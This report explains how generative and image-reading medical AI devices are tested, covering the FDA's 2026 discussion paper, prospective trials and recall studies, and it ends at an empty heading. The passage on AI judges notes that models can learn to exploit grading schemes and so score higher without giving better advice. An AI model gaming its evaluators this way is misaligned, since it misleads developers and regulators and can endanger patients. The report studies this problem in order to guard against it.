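Generative AI, which composes new text or images, is harder to grade than AI that reads X-rays, where even a grainy image has one right answer. Suppose the imagined company adds a chat assistant built on a large language model. A patient types that his chest hurts and he can't catch his breath. The assistant asks him some questions, then advises him to go to hospital, see a doctor this week or rest at home.

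Patients can describe the same collapsed lung in many ways. If a message varies in ten respects, such as spelling, tone and the order of the symptoms, and each can take three forms, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions of it before the assistant has asked anything. The answers also vary, and someone has to judge each one. "Go to the emergency department" and "call an ambulance" may both be right, while a third answer may give the right advice but add that the cause is probably a pulled muscle. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA accepts that tests developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices.

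Unlike a locked detector, a generative product can give different outputs for the same input, as FDA (2024) noted in its questions to an advisory committee. A score of about 90% on a single run through 100 cases is therefore ambiguous. The product might be right every time on 90 cases and wrong every time on the other ten, which the company could find and fix. Or it might be right nine times in ten on every case, so that the chance of five correct answers in a row to the same patient is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

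### The same patient in different words

The closest text equivalent to adding grain to an image is rewriting a patient's message without changing its medical content. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) separates changes to single words, such as typing errors and synonyms, from changes to sentence structure, such as reordered clauses. It also counts negations as word changes, but turning "no fever" into "fever" changes the medical content, so a different answer may be correct. The models it compares, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are several generations old.

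The tone of a patient's message can greatly affect a model's accuracy. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared five language models with clinicians on triage advice, and included versions of patients' messages in colourful or uncertain language. Average accuracy was 18.5 percentage points below the baseline for Qwen, 15.4 for DeepSeek, 10.9 for GPT-4o and 8.2 for Llama. On one triage task, the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 95.3% to 73.6% when the language was colourful.

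These drops probably overstate the effect of tone. The researchers reworded messages from only two of their question collections, but the baseline included all of them, so the questions differed as well as the wording. Clinicians' accuracy was also lower on the reworded messages, by as much as 7.6 points on one task (92.1% to 84.5%). If tone doesn't sway clinicians, most of their drop comes from harder questions, and the same may be true of most of Llama's drop. Qwen's drop is too large to explain that way.

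*Green Shielding* (2026) found that hiding a question's answer options cut accuracy by 22.2% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and by 3.9% on the harder MedXpertQA. Adding a sentence expressing urgency and anxiety, or retelling the case in the first person, had smaller effects. Patients don't supply a list of possible diagnoses, so the result without options is more relevant to the company's assistant.

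To measure the effect of tone, the company should test the same cases in plain and anxious wording, and rerun the plain wording to see how many results change when the tone doesn't. Suppose the assistant answers 360 of 400 plain messages correctly. On anxious versions of the same messages, it gets 36 of those 360 wrong and 16 of the other 40 right, for a total of 340, a drop of 5 percentage points. If rerunning the plain messages also loses 12 correct answers and gains 12, then only some of the 52 changed results are due to tone.

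Robustness to noise and performance in new populations are hard to separate when the input is text, because people who make many typing errors may be elderly, in pain or writing in their second language. Suppose an AI assistant is right on 90% of tidy messages and 80% of untidy ones. Its accuracy is 89% in a town where 10% of messages are untidy and 84% in a town where 60% are, even if the two towns have the same illnesses.

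### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change, and does not address whether current law would permit the approaches it discusses. Binding rules could be far off. The FDA followed a 2019 discussion paper on AI devices more broadly with an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

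The FDA suggests placing each software function on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts, with four levels: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other measures how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, reports the agency's examples. Among functions that only give information, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks as less risky than ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

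The company couldn't lower its assistant's position on the grid by adding "talk to your doctor" to every answer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA also recognises a conversation may start with general information and become more directive. A test of single replies could therefore miss the riskiest part. But Covington points out that it isn't clear how the grid relates to the existing device classes, and that the FDA hasn't said how much testing each part of the grid would require.

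Before sale, a product would go through a set of benchmark tests and then "clinical confirmation" under more realistic conditions. This process is based on how doctors are trained and licensed. The FDA lists ten elements for the benchmarks and would choose among them according to the product's use and risk.

| Element | What the developer would test |
|---|---|
| S.1 Recognising danger | Sending patients for urgent care too late, or too readily |
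| S.2 Staying within scope | Resisting manipulation, without refusing proper requests |
| S.3 Expressing uncertainty | False confidence; deferring to a clinician when appropriate |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups |
| E.2 Gathering information | Follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too early |
| E.3 Numbers | Doses by weight or kidney function, units, implausible values |
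| E.4 Communication | Clarity, empathy, coercive language, users' overreliance |
| R.1 Robustness, reliability, reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, order of information, long conversations |
| R.2 Subgroup performance | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, levels of literacy |
| A.1 Acting as an agent | Safe plans, spotting tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps |

None of the FDA's special controls for image-reading software requires a stress test, and R.1 would fill that gap. For the chat assistant, the company might take 300 cases, write each in four ways and run each version five times, producing 6,000 answers. It should vary where the important fact appears, since an assistant that responds to breathlessness in the first line may miss it after two paragraphs about a sore knee. It should also run some conversations of thirty or forty messages to check whether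 the assistant's answers still account for a blood thinner the patient mentioned at the start.

The 6,000 answers still come from only 300 cases. If 30 of these are emergencies and the assistant handles 27 correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity to emergencies is 74% to 97%. More paraphrases would show how stable its answers are, but they wouldn't narrow that range much.

R.2 needs two kinds of evidence. Rewriting a case in another dialect keeps the illness constant, which isolates the effect of language. But real speakers of that dialect may have different illnesses and leave out different details, and a rewrite by someone who doesn't speak it may be a caricature. The company also needs real messages from those patients, with diagnoses. For either element, the FDA hasn't set a pass mark, a number of paraphrases or a largest acceptable gap between groups. In *Regulating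 a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) objects that the agency doesn't discuss how developers should derive acceptance criteria, and argues that this question should come before the choice of tests.

The test would cover the finished device, including its instructions, safeguards and sources of information. A high published score for the underlying language model would be weak evidence of how the device performs, because the company's instructions might make the assistant recommend hospital care too rarely.

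### From the exam to the clinic

The FDA describes five forms of clinical confirmation, which Innolitics lists in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure:

1. Run the product on stored messages or records from real patients.
2. Run it in a working clinic but hide its output from the people giving care (shadow deployment).
3. Have trained actors play patients and talk to it.
4. Have clinicians judge its answers to real cases.
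5. Follow patients in a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

Not every product would need the fifth. The first two have a weakness for the chat assistant that they don't have for a detector, because the patient can't answer the assistant's questions. A stored conversation contains the patient's answers to a nurse's questions, so if the assistant would have asked something else, such as whether the pain came on suddenly, the record may have no answer. In shadow deployment, the patient never sees the assistant's questions. Actors can reply, so the third form may reveal more than the second for this product, although actors know their lines and may describe symptoms more clearly than frightened patients do.

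The result also depends on whom the product has to match. The FDA suggests a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Suppose the assistant gives the right advice in 85% of cases, a typical family doctor in 80% and an emergency specialist in 92%. The assistant passes if compared with the family doctor but fails if compared with the specialist. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA also asks about comparing products with the care patients would otherwise get, which may be none. Comparison with no care is fair for a tool meant for people who can't reach a doctor at night, but it makes the test very easy to pass for a tool that people will use instead of calling a doctor.

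### Who marks the answers

Clinicians are expensive, so developers want other language models to mark most of the answers. The FDA would expect judges to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model, even when the judge is a language model. Innolitics, which sells testing and regulatory services to device makers, welcomes this. It suggests clinicians could mark 1,000 reports and use them to train an AI judge to mark the next 9,000, and it has proposed auditing such judges against acceptance rates above 95%.

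When dangerous answers are rare, a judge can miss them and still agree with clinicians on most answers. If 3% of the assistant's answers are dangerous, a judge that approved every answer would agree with the clinicians 97% of the time. The company should report the judge's sensitivity, the share of dangerous answers it catches, which requires collecting enough dangerous answers for clinicians to mark.

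Adding more AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 10% of dangerous answers, a majority vote misses 2.8% when their errors are independent, but 10% when they all miss the same answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites evidence that judges from different model families share errors, and that models trained on medical marking schemes can learn to exploit them. A company that uses one AI judge both to choose an update and to mark the result could therefore believe the update gives better advice when it has only learned to score higher. The paper proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a judge selects under a predetermined change control plan, and notes that the FDA hasn't said what evidence such an update needs.

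### UpDoc, a narrowly bounded product

UpDoc is software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* shows that the agency received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the software on 23 December. The company announced the clearance in June 2026 and said the product uses language models that talk to patients, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026).

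A clinician sets the limits for UpDoc's product, and fixed rules calculate each change in insulin within them, so the language model does not choose the dose. The product is available only on prescription, and patients with type 1 diabetes must not use it. The FDA classed it as a drug dose calculator, under a regulation originally for devices that calculate normal lung function. Digital Health Insights reports that UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, rejects the description "AI doctor". These restrictions may explain why MedTech Dive still wrote that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. If only the fixed rules count as the medical function, the language model is part of the interface.

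With this design, developers can test most of the product with conventional methods. The inputs to the dosing rules are numbers, and each combination has one right answer, so a developer can check thousands of combinations automatically. The remaining risk is in the conversation. If a patient says his blood sugar was "one eighteen" and the software records 180, the rules will calculate the dose from the wrong reading, even if they work correctly. UpDoc can also take readings from a glucose monitor by Bluetooth, which avoids this mistake.

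Innolitics' copy of the FDA summary lists, among other evidence, compliance with standards for software development, cybersecurity and human factors (how safely people can use the product). These standards don't prescribe tests with paraphrases, accents or repeated runs. An earlier clinical trial doesn't establish how well the cleared version handles them either, because the trial ended three months before UpDoc was founded. UpDoc shows how a company can get a conversational product cleared by letting the conversation decide very little. Its clearance is a much weaker precedent for the chest-pain assistant, whose advice comes from the language model.

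### What the public comments dispute

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, which disagreed on how to regulate these products. One dispute is over the word "competency". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, because a general claim of competence could imply human-like ability. The two positions differ little in practice, since the FDA's ten elements already include those tasks and the agency would test each product for its intended use.

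The disagreement is about how well a test result predicts performance on cases outside the test. Examiners trust a young doctor who passes because people who can diagnose a difficult case from a tidy description can usually do so from a rambling one. This doesn't reliably hold for language models. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, GPT-4o and Qwen started close to the clinicians' level, but their performance fell much more than the clinicians' when the tone changed. This result supports the Chamber's preference for narrow claims, but it also supports testing more widely than a narrow claim might seem to need.

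The Chamber also opposes treating products for patients as riskier by default. It argues that the safeguards between an answer and a medical decision matter more than who reads the answer. That is reasonable for software that helps a patient prepare for an appointment, but the chest-pain assistant may have no such safeguards. It also has to work with whatever the patient types, while a product for doctors would usually get a more orderly account.

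Developers and clinicians also disagree over responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be accountable for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own products. The Chamber wants industry and standards bodies to help write the tests. Both positions are compatible with thorough testing before sale, provided that the companies that help write the tests don't also set the passing scores. Innolitics would have most testing done after sale instead of before, and the FDA has invited comment on this trade-off.

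### Shared exams and leaked questions

A shared test would let reviewers compare products directly, which they can't do when each company designs its own. It would also stop companies from choosing easy cases. The FDA recognises three weaknesses of public benchmarks: contamination, saturation and unrepresentative cases.

Contamination means that test questions were in the training data. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions and 300 have leaked. If the model gets 98% of the leaked questions right and 80% of the others, it scores 85.4%, more than five points above its real ability. The company can look for leakage by rewriting the questions, but if the score drops, the model may have memorised the originals or it may be fragile to changes in wording. Either way the original score was too high. Testing the model on entirely new cases of similar difficulty, written in the old style, would help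 to tell the two apart, because a model that had memorised the old exam would still do worse on them.

An exam is saturated when most products score so well that it no longer distinguishes them. If one product scores 97% on 500 questions and another 98%, the margin of error on each is more than one percentage point, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. The scores also don't show how dangerous the errors are, and the first product's 15 wrong answers could all be missed emergencies. Harder questions can restore a ranking, but they tend to concern rare diseases, and a triage assistant more often needs to recognise a common emergency in a badly written message.

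Unrepresentative cases therefore seem the most serious of the three problems for a regulator. Keeping questions secret prevents leaks, and harder questions reduce saturation, but neither makes an exam's cases resemble the patients in a particular town. The chest-pain company could test its model on a shared exam for basic safety, then on several hundred real messages from the places where it plans to sell, with their original spelling and tone.

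Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA has asked whether independent organisations could hold secret test sets. Secrecy is harder to maintain for a chat assistant than for software that runs on a hospital's own computers. If the assistant sends every message to a model developer's servers, the developer receives the test questions the first time anyone runs the test. A contract can forbid training on them, and the organisation can replace some questions each year. The FDA has also suggested a voluntary master file, in which model developers would confidentially describe their training data and results for subgroups. Reviewers could use it to check whether test questions had leaked into the training data, but Innolitics quotes the FDA's concern that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

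## Prospective studies in real clinics

A prospective study is the most demanding form of clinical confirmation on the FDA's list for generative products, and any clinical AI system can go through one. Researchers enrol patients before anyone knows what the system will find, then record what happens. Stored images leave out much of this. When a technician repeats a blurred chest X-ray, for example, only the second image may be archived. Stored images also can't show whether a nurse acts on the software's result, or whether a patient who is told to see a specialist goes. The audits of approval files found prospective studies for at most a tenth of authorised devices, so the three products below are exceptions.

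### IDx-DR in American primary care

IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy and gives a result without a doctor viewing the images. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. The main evidence came from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. A certified photographer then took wider, three-dimensional pictures and a cross-sectional scan of the same eyes, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The software's maker, IDx, paid for the trial, so an outside company locked the software and kept IDx away from it until the data were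 final.

The sensitivity was 87.2% and the specificity 90.7%. The paper compares these with endpoints of 85% and 82.5%, but the formal test only required ruling out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The lower confidence limit for sensitivity was 81.8%, so the trial comfortably passed the test for sensitivity but did not show that the true sensitivity is above 85%.

An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images. Abràmoff and colleagues give likely reasons for the drop. In the laboratory, experts had graded the same flat photographs that the software saw, so they would have missed some of the same disease. The photographs taken by clinic staff were also worse, and the patients were less selected.

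### How to count patients without a usable image

IDx-DR checks the quality of each photograph and prompts staff to retake it if the quality is too low. After three failed attempts, staff widen the pupils with eye drops and try up to three more times. About 65% of participants needed only one round of photographs, and 24% needed the drops. After any retakes, the software gave a result for 819 (96.1%) of the 852 people whom the reading centre had graded.

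The published accuracy figures leave those 33 people out, although ten of them had the disease. The raw counts show how much this matters.

| How the 33 are counted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173 / 198 = 87.4% | 556 / 621 = 89.5% |
| As if the software had found no disease | 173 / 208 = 83.2% | 579 / 644 = 89.9% |
| As if the software had found disease | 183 / 208 = 88.0% | 556 / 644 = 86.3% |

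The right row depends on what the clinic does with patients who have no result. If it refers them all to an eye doctor, the third row applies, and the clinic makes extra referrals. If nobody follows them up, the software has in effect missed ten more cases. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* defends including ungradable images in accuracy figures, because cataracts often spoil the photographs in Vietnam and those patients need an eye clinic anyway.

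People without a usable image are rarely a random sample. In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, they were 72 on average, older than the people with usable photographs. The IDx-DR trial left 73 people who completed the procedures out of its accuracy analysis, 33 because they had no software result and 40 because they had no completed expert grading. Nearly half of the 73 had a clouded lens or one that could not be graded, compared with a tenth of everyone else.

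The people left out of the analysis included 13% of the Black participants (34 of 265) and 6% of the white ones (34 of 557). The paper reports no significant difference by race, but a direct comparison of those two groups gives a p-value of about 0.001. Cataracts or differences between sites might explain the gap. The trial's finding that race had no significant effect on accuracy applies only to people who stayed in the analysis.

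The trial also provides little evidence about some groups and other camera models. Only 12 of the 819 people analysed were Asian, and every practice used the same model of camera. When the maker paired an updated system with a cheaper handheld camera that captures less of the retina, it ran a new prospective study at eight American practices in 2023, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

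The Hospitalist reports that in AI-assisted eye screening at Temple University, 42.5% of the photographs from primary care were ungradable. This is far higher than the IDx-DR figure, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the Temple figure counts photographs and the IDx-DR figure counts patients after several attempts. The study's leader, Madelyn Class, pointed out that medical assistants took the pictures in primary care, while the specialist clinics, which did better, had a trained photographer.

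### Google's retinal system in Thailand

Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and may wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read the images. Google's system can return a result in less than ten minutes, and it already had a CE mark covering Thailand when 11 clinics there began using it, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

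In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed the nurses who used Google's system. They report that it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality photographs and set it to reject poor ones, but nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw nothing wrong. Each image also had to be uploaded, so a slow connection delayed screening. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

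A stress test could have predicted the refusals, and a developer might have counted them as a success, since refusing an unreadable image is safer than guessing. In the clinics, however, a refusal could mean that a patient had to miss a day's work. During the study, the researchers changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images with the patient's records, instead of every such patient being referred automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

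Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have serious retinopathy, and the software rejects a fifth of the images in both groups. Of the 80 ill patients with usable images, it finds 73, for a sensitivity of 91%. Of the 720 healthy ones, it clears 687, for a specificity of 95%. If the clinic sends everyone with a rejected image to a specialist, 93 of the 100 ill patients are referred, but so are 213 of the 900 healthy ones, and the specificity of the whole service is 76%. If the clinic sends people with rejected images home instead, the service's sensitivity is 73%.

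*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the accuracy study that ran alongside this fieldwork. The study followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, and a retina specialist checked every image for safety. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists. Its specificity was 95.4%, almost the same as the specialists' 95.5%. The study excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph. Google and a Bangkok hospital paid for it.

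Google's system recognised the disease well in a national screening programme, but poor photographs and slow connections caused much of the trouble in the clinics. A regulator who had asked only for external validation on stored, gradable Thai photographs would probably have seen the system's accuracy but missed these problems.

Neither study shows that fewer people went blind. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, call several of the supposed advantages, such as patients being more likely to attend a referral, "implied but unproven". They also warn that specialist care may not be available. In the accuracy study, 31.5% of patients got a referral, including people with ungradable images or poor eyesight. Thailand aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year. At the same referral rate, meeting that target would send about 850,000 people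 a year to 200 specialists, or more than 4,000 each.

### AI-supported mammography in Sweden

Researchers need a comparison group to find out whether patients do better with an AI system than without it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a system called Transpara first scored the images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, with the software marking suspicious areas.

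| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end was below the limit of 20% more that the researchers had set in advance, so they could conclude that AI-supported reading was no worse by that standard. An earlier analysis found that AI-supported reading cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

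The rise in sensitivity was significant (p = 0.031), but most of it came from cancers that would probably not have become apparent within two years. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. With the control group's 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 338/431, or 78.4%. Finding the extra cancers early may save lives, or some might never have done any harm. The next screening rounds should help show which is the case.

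Showing that a 12% fall is real would take a much bigger trial. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 at the usual 5% level, the formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.00176 + 0.00155) / (0.00176 − 0.00155)² ≈ 590,000 women per group

That is about 11 times as many as the Swedish trial had. If a regulator required proof of fewer interval cancers, few countries could run the necessary trial.

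The gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are hard to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The trial is weaker evidence for other countries and machines, because it used one type of mammography machine and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Schurz and colleagues found that a threshold set on one manufacturer's images can miss up to a third of the cancers on another's. A hospital with different machines might therefore send too few mammograms to a second radiologist, a problem the Swedish trial could not have revealed. The trial's researchers also did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether the benefit was equal across ethnic groups.

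### Three designs and what each costs

Shadow running, which some researchers call a silent trial, is the cheapest way to test a system on patients as they arrive. Staff don't see the system's output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British hospital trust that tested chest X-ray software this way. Because the test didn't change patients' care, the trust's own governance teams could approve it as a service evaluation.

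A prospective study can expose failures that nobody thought to test for. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On stored images its AUC was 0.90. On new patients it fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and the model labelled every kidney as obstructed. The team noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but allowing for both raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were compressed JPEG files, and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85.

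In their London shadow run, Kelly and colleagues likewise found obstacles unrelated to accuracy. The national screening software could not import the AI's results automatically, and eight of the nine services whose staff the team interviewed still relied on paper. The AI also can't process every woman's images, so a service that let it replace the second reader would still need a second human to read the rest.

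In a single-arm study, such as the IDx-DR trial, everyone gets the AI and a separate reference test. A variant compares each patient's result with and without the AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier Swedish study in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and mammograms with high AI scores also went to the consensus meeting. This design needs fewer women than a randomised trial because each woman is her own comparison, but it can't show how radiologists would behave if they saw the AI's marks or worked without a colleague.

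| Design | Cost | Time in the examples | Question it answers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Low, since care doesn't change | 2 to 5 months | Does the system work on current patients, machines and files? | How staff and patients react to the output |
| Single-arm study | Moderate; needs trained staff and a reference test for each patient | 7 months (IDx-DR), 15 months (Thailand) | How accurate is it in the intended users' hands, and how often does it give no result? | Whether patients do better than they would without it |
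| Randomised trial | High | Nearly 5 years from first patient to final result (Sweden) | Is care with the system better than care without it? | Rare outcomes and small groups |

Shadow running has no agreed standard yet. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a July 2026 review, cites an earlier review that found no formal guidance and widely varying methods. If a regulator accepted such evidence without setting rules, a company could run its software silently at just one hospital, chosen for convenience, and for only three weeks when the hospital was not busy.

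### Should a trial come before authorisation?

The case for requiring trials is strongest where a system changes what people do. When Google's retinal system went into the Thai clinics, it had a CE mark and accuracy above 90%, but nobody yet knew how busy nurses would handle the photographs it rejected. Emma Beede told MIT Technology Review that developers have to understand how such tools will work for people in context before they are widely deployed. Radiologists who trust a low score may also look less carefully, which a standalone test can't measure.

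The most obvious objection to prospective studies is delay. The Swedish trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026, but its first safety results came out in 2023. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, AI-supported reading had not reduced cancer detection in this early analysis of 80,033 women. A regulator could authorise a product based on a result like this while the trial continued.

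How long a trial takes depends mostly on its outcome. Interval cancers take two years to appear, but the ACCESS trial only had to check whether young people with diabetes completed their eye screening. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that the autonomous AI raised completion to 100%. The imagined chest X-ray company could switch its software on and off on random days at several hospitals and measure how soon patients with a collapsed lung get treatment, an outcome known within hours.

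A second objection is that a trial tests only one version of the software. The Swedish trial used Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, on Norwegian mammograms, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Two radiologists would therefore read more of these cancers under the Swedish trial's rules. But the two versions gave the top score to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5% for version 2.1 and 45.0% for version 1.7), so the newer version might not do better on the trial's main outcome.

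That comparison used stored images and cost far less than a new trial. If a new version scores at least as well on the same patients, and staff use it in the same way, the old trial remains good evidence. This only works when people know which version the trial tested. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) examined 131 studies of AI eye products on sale and found that only 27% stated which version they tested.

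The objection that trials recruit narrowly is harder to answer. Lunde reports that the few registered trials of authorised devices often excluded vulnerable people. *Telemedicine and artificial intelligence in family medicine practice*, a review from August 2026, found only three randomised trials of AI, and most of the 13 trials of telemedicine or AI it covered took place in rich countries. New studies don't necessarily widen the range of patients much. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of one retinal product, with just over 1,200 patients in total. A group making up 5% of those patients would number about 60, most of them without the disease.

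In a prospective study, a company has to wait for cases of collapsed lung instead of picking them from an archive. A reasonably precise estimate of sensitivity requires 138 cases, and the district hospital that sees 40 a year would need almost three and a half years to supply them. Stored images are therefore the better source for rare groups and old machines, and a trial at two teaching hospitals would be a poor replacement.

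Shadow running at varied hospitals avoids part of this trade-off, because adding a site costs little. With the same budget, a company might randomise patients at two hospitals or run its software silently at ten, including a rural one with a twenty-year-old X-ray machine. Using ten hospitals is the better way to test whether the software works on unfamiliar patients and grainy images. But when software would replace one of two human readers, as in Sweden, the main risk is how the remaining reader behaves when nobody else is checking, and shadow running doesn't test that.

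## What happens after approval, and how much testing can wait until then

In its first month at 200 hospitals, the imagined chest X-ray software would read far more X-rays than the company had used in all its tests. No company could afford to gather that much evidence beforehand. Regulators in the United States and Britain are considering whether some testing can wait until a product is on sale. The risk in waiting depends on how soon somebody would notice a failure and how many patients it would harm before then.

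### Recalls

In an American recall, the company may take a device off the market or just correct it, for example with a software update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), in 182 recall events. They attributed 109 of these events to diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 to delays or loss of function, and 27 to physical or biochemical hazards.

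Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of authorisation, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. That percentage is a share of events, not of devices. Lee and colleagues estimate that 96.6% of devices got through the first year without a recall, and 91.8% got through five years. The events aren't independent, because the team counted every pairing of a recall number and a device, so one fault in six related scanners could count six times. Corrections can be slow. At the end of the study, 108 of the recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

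Ren and colleagues followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024 and found that companies had recalled 43 (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. The two studies cover largely the same devices, so their similar recall rates of about 5% are not independent evidence.

### Does skipping validation lead to recalls?

Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds, and these companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The team suggests that investors may push these companies to launch early, but says this needs more study.

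The type of device may explain part of both results. Software that only reads images can't burn or poison anyone, so the recalls for physical and biochemical hazards must involve hardware. Large publicly traded companies make many of the scanners on the FDA's list. Scanner makers generally don't report results for specific clinical tasks, so their scanners are likely to count as unvalidated. Scanners also have motors, cables and cooling systems that can fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

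A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that clinical studies make no difference to recalls, but companies recall 15% of scanners and 4% of software products:

| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners without a clinical study | 160 | 24 |
| Scanners with a clinical study | 40 | 6 |
| Software without a clinical study | 200 | 8 |
| Software with a clinical study | 600 | 24 |

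Companies later recalled 32 of the 360 devices without a study (8.9%) and 30 of the 640 with one (4.7%). The odds of a recall were about twice as high without a study, although the studies themselves did not prevent any recalls.

Lee and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty, but this does not account for differences between scanners and image-reading software, which both belong to radiology. They did not adjust for units sold, and a fault is more likely to be found in a product that 5,000 hospitals use than in one that five use. They also took validation status from the FDA's public summaries, which leave out some tests that companies ran.

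Ren and colleagues found a weaker link. At any given time after authorisation, devices with no information about clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the risk of recall, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the paper's conclusion that missing information "was associated with a higher chance of recall" is too strong. It also includes 2.8, so the result doesn't contradict Lee's.

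Incorrect use had a larger estimated effect in Ren's study (3.33 times the risk, with an interval from 0.97 to 10.71). If that estimate is right, some recalls result from how people use a device, and a test on stored images would not reveal those problems.

The evidence doesn't show that validation prevents recalls. A fairer test would compare software only with other software, adjust for the number of hospitals using each product, and take validation status from the FDA's confidential files. A regulator could still use missing validation to decide which products to monitor most closely, because it could help predict recalls even if it doesn't cause them.

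### Wrong answers that nobody reports

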